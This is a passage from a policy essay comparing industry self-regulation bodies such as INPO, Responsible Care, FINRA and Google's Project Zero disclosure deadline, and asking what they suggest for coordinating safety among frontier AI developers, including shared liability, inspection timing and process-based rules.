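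These counts suggest that the extension matters more than it appears to from the headline figures. Subtracting the later period from the lifetime total leaves 204 earlier flaws, of which companies fixed about 83% in time. Since then, they have fixed about 85% within 90 days, barely more than before. Nearly all the rise to 96.9% comes from fixes that arrived in the extra 14 days. Some companies may have used the extension only because it was available, but a slightly more flexible rule evidently led to far fewer missed deadlines.

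The team lists only ten other exceptions in 2,103 cases. One gave 216 days to Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in computer processors. Google also publishes a separate rule that allows only seven days for flaws that attackers are already using.

The deadline seems to have changed companies' behaviour. According to Project Zero, one company's response time improved by 40% over seven years, and another doubled the regularity of its security updates. These are the team's own figures, and it admits that some companies handle its reports at the expense of those without a deadline. The fix rate may therefore overstate the benefit to users.

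Google's disclosure deadline is the best example here of a predictable rule that came first and changed what other firms did. But Google did not need anyone's agreement, because it could publish a flaw even if the other company objected. An AI developer could set a similar deadline for jailbreaks it finds in rivals' released models, but not to make a rival train its next model more slowly, because it would have nothing comparable to publish.

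### What came first and what made it last

| Institution | Did a stable norm come before cooperation? | What enforced it | Speed of technical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | No, although federal rules already set a minimum | Other utilities, insurance costs and a regulator that could close plants | Slow, since reactors run for decades |
| Responsible Care | A published code came before firms changed their conduct, but it set no level of pollution | Peer pressure, then outside certification from 2005 | Fairly slow, with occasional large changes to plants |
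| FINRA | A code came first but did not bind everyone | Fines, suspension and expulsion under a federal law | Fast in trading methods, slower in firms' duties to customers |
| Project Zero | Yes, one team's deadline | Publication of the flaw | Fast |

None of these cases clearly shows a norm without a penalty leading firms to accept a large cost. The nearest exception is the fall in chemical accidents, but that probably saved companies money. INPO is the clearest counterexample to the claim that a detailed norm has to come before coordination, but a regulator backed it, and frontier AI developers have no such regulator.

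INPO and Responsible Care both followed deadly or frightening accidents, and American securities law followed the crash of 1929. Some of these institutions' apparent effect may be due to fear, which would have made firms more careful for a while anyway.

### Why firms copy familiar institutions

FINRA may not have been the best model for the AI companies, even though it was an obvious one. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, identifies three pressures that make organisations in the same field grow more alike. Governments and powerful partners can require a particular form, and professionals with similar training tend to favour similar solutions. Organisations also imitate others that seem successful, especially when their own goals are ambiguous or they do not understand their technology well. The last condition fits AI safety fairly well,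 since developers still disagree about how to measure the dangers they want to prevent.

When people are unsure how to design an institution, it is often sensible to copy an existing one, because a known design saves time and reassures outsiders. For example, FINRA is probably familiar even to senators who don't know what a capability threshold is. But the visible parts of an institution, such as its board, rulebook and inspectors, are easier to copy than the conditions that made it work.

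The debate about offshore drilling shows how loosely people can use such models. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, the National Commission recommended that the oil industry set up its own safety body. The commission relied much more on INPO than on Responsible Care, which it discussed only briefly. Yet Finger and Gamper-Rabindran object that it took Responsible Care as its model when no study had shown that any such programme reduced accidents. Ellis doubts that other industries can easily replicate INPO, and his reasons are a good guide to what AI companies would have to replace.

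### Rivals, secrets, liability and the state

It helps AI companies that there are few of them. Six signed the White House Accord, whereas INPO had 26 members and Responsible Care had about 160. A small group can meet in one room, as the nuclear chief executives do. But AI developers can lose customers to each other whenever they withdraw a model, whereas nuclear utilities are largely regional and compete so little that one gains almost nothing when another has to shut a reactor. Every American nuclear utility also belongs to INPO, while the leading Chinese AI developers have joined none of the joint efforts.

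Conduct is also harder to observe in AI. Ellis notes that nuclear utilities used essentially identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect from each other, so an engineer from one plant could inspect another. If a Google engineer spent two weeks inspecting OpenAI's training methods, OpenAI would have good reason to worry about revealing trade secrets. Embedded evaluators from outside the industry avoid this problem, but few of them will have trained a frontier model. King and Lenox could judge the chemical companies only because the law required plants to report their emissions, and they doubt that a similar study would be possible in many other industries. Outsiders can test released AI models, much as Project Zero tests software, but not models that developers haven't released.

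AI developers do not share liability the way nuclear utilities do. Suppose five developers agreed to split the damages from any AI disaster equally, and one of them cut corners in a way that added a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster. Expected damages would rise by $100 million. The careless developer would bear $20 million of that and its four rivals the other $80 million, whereas without the agreement it would bear the full amount, provided it could pay. The rivals would have a strong reason to inspect it, but it would have less reason to be careful. Shared liability therefore works best when the others can see what a careless member is doing and make it pay more.

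In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, wants the law to require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised insurer that they own together. A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owned, because that would only move the risk between its own accounts. Trout does not expect the jointly owned insurer to appear without government intervention, so this approach depends on enforcement.

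The last condition is a state that can license a company or close it. King and Lenox, following Rees, describe the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that INPO could call on when a utility refused to improve. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* stresses that nuclear operators depend entirely on government permission. American AI developers do not need a licence to train or release a model. The government can still cut off access within hours, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 showed, but an order without a settled procedure gives companies little guidance on how to avoid the next one. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission have a dangerous general-purpose model withdrawn from the market.

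A voluntary body could even make a state less willing to regulate. The National Commission describes how American electric utilities opposed federal rules on coal ash and offered a voluntary plan, after which the Environmental Protection Agency backed away from regulating. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of the waste. Regulation might not have prevented this, but governments should be wary of treating a plan for an AI standards body as a reason to wait.

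### When the inspection lasts longer than the model

AI differs most from nuclear power in how fast it changes. A reactor changes little over one of INPO's 24-month inspection cycles, but Google replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash after about eight weeks of general availability. A developer that replaced its main model that often would go through 13 models in one cycle, and inspectors might examine only one of them. A six-week inspection that started at launch would finish two weeks before the model was replaced.

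A good grade could then mislead customers and rivals into trusting a developer because of a model it no longer sold, while its newer models had abilities that nobody outside the company had tested. After a poor grade, the developer might waste effort fixing problems that had disappeared with the old model.

Long gaps between inspections also give a dishonest developer time to get ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer that cheated could gain a lead equal to a year of development at top speed if rivals learned about each other only from inspections every 24 months and safety advanced at half that speed. Inspections triggered by events, such as the start of a large training run, would suit AI better than inspections on a fixed schedule.

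### Rules about process

Inspectors could also examine the company instead of the model. They could ask who has the authority to stop a training run, what happens after a failed test, and whether staff can report a problem without fear. The answers may stay valid across many models.

Each of the other industries offers some support for this idea. INPO looks at how well a plant trains its staff and corrects mistakes, and it discourages inspectors from just following a checklist. FINRA requires members to observe "just and equitable principles of trade", a duty that has remained in force as trading moved from telephones to algorithms. Project Zero's 90-day deadline has lasted more than a decade in a fast-changing industry because it concerns how quickly a company responds, not what its software does.

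Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost a submarine about every three years to causes other than combat. After the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963, the Navy took 54 days to set up a safety system called SUBSAFE, and by the time of the National Commission's report it had lost no submarine certified under that system. The managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved. The Navy also regularly rewrites the detailed requirements. But everyone involved answers to the same Navy, so SUBSAFE is better evidence about how to run one AI company than about how to coordinate several.

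Responsible Care is the obvious counterexample, because its rules were also about process, lasted for years and apparently did nothing to reduce pollution. The difference may be that nobody with power over the companies judged the results. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King observes that effective programmes rely on outside pressure or the threat of regulation, and evaluate compliance clearly and impartially. For AI companies, this suggests combining lasting rules about process with tests of each new model, even if the tests have to change.

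Rules about process can go out of date too. Suppose a standard required two engineers to approve every training experiment. That might work well at ten experiments a day, but if AI agents started 1,000 a day, the engineers would soon approve them without reading them. King adds that effective programmes have a forum for negotiating new rules as they grow. An AI standards body would need a forum that could meet within weeks, and developers would need to know in advance who could call the meeting.
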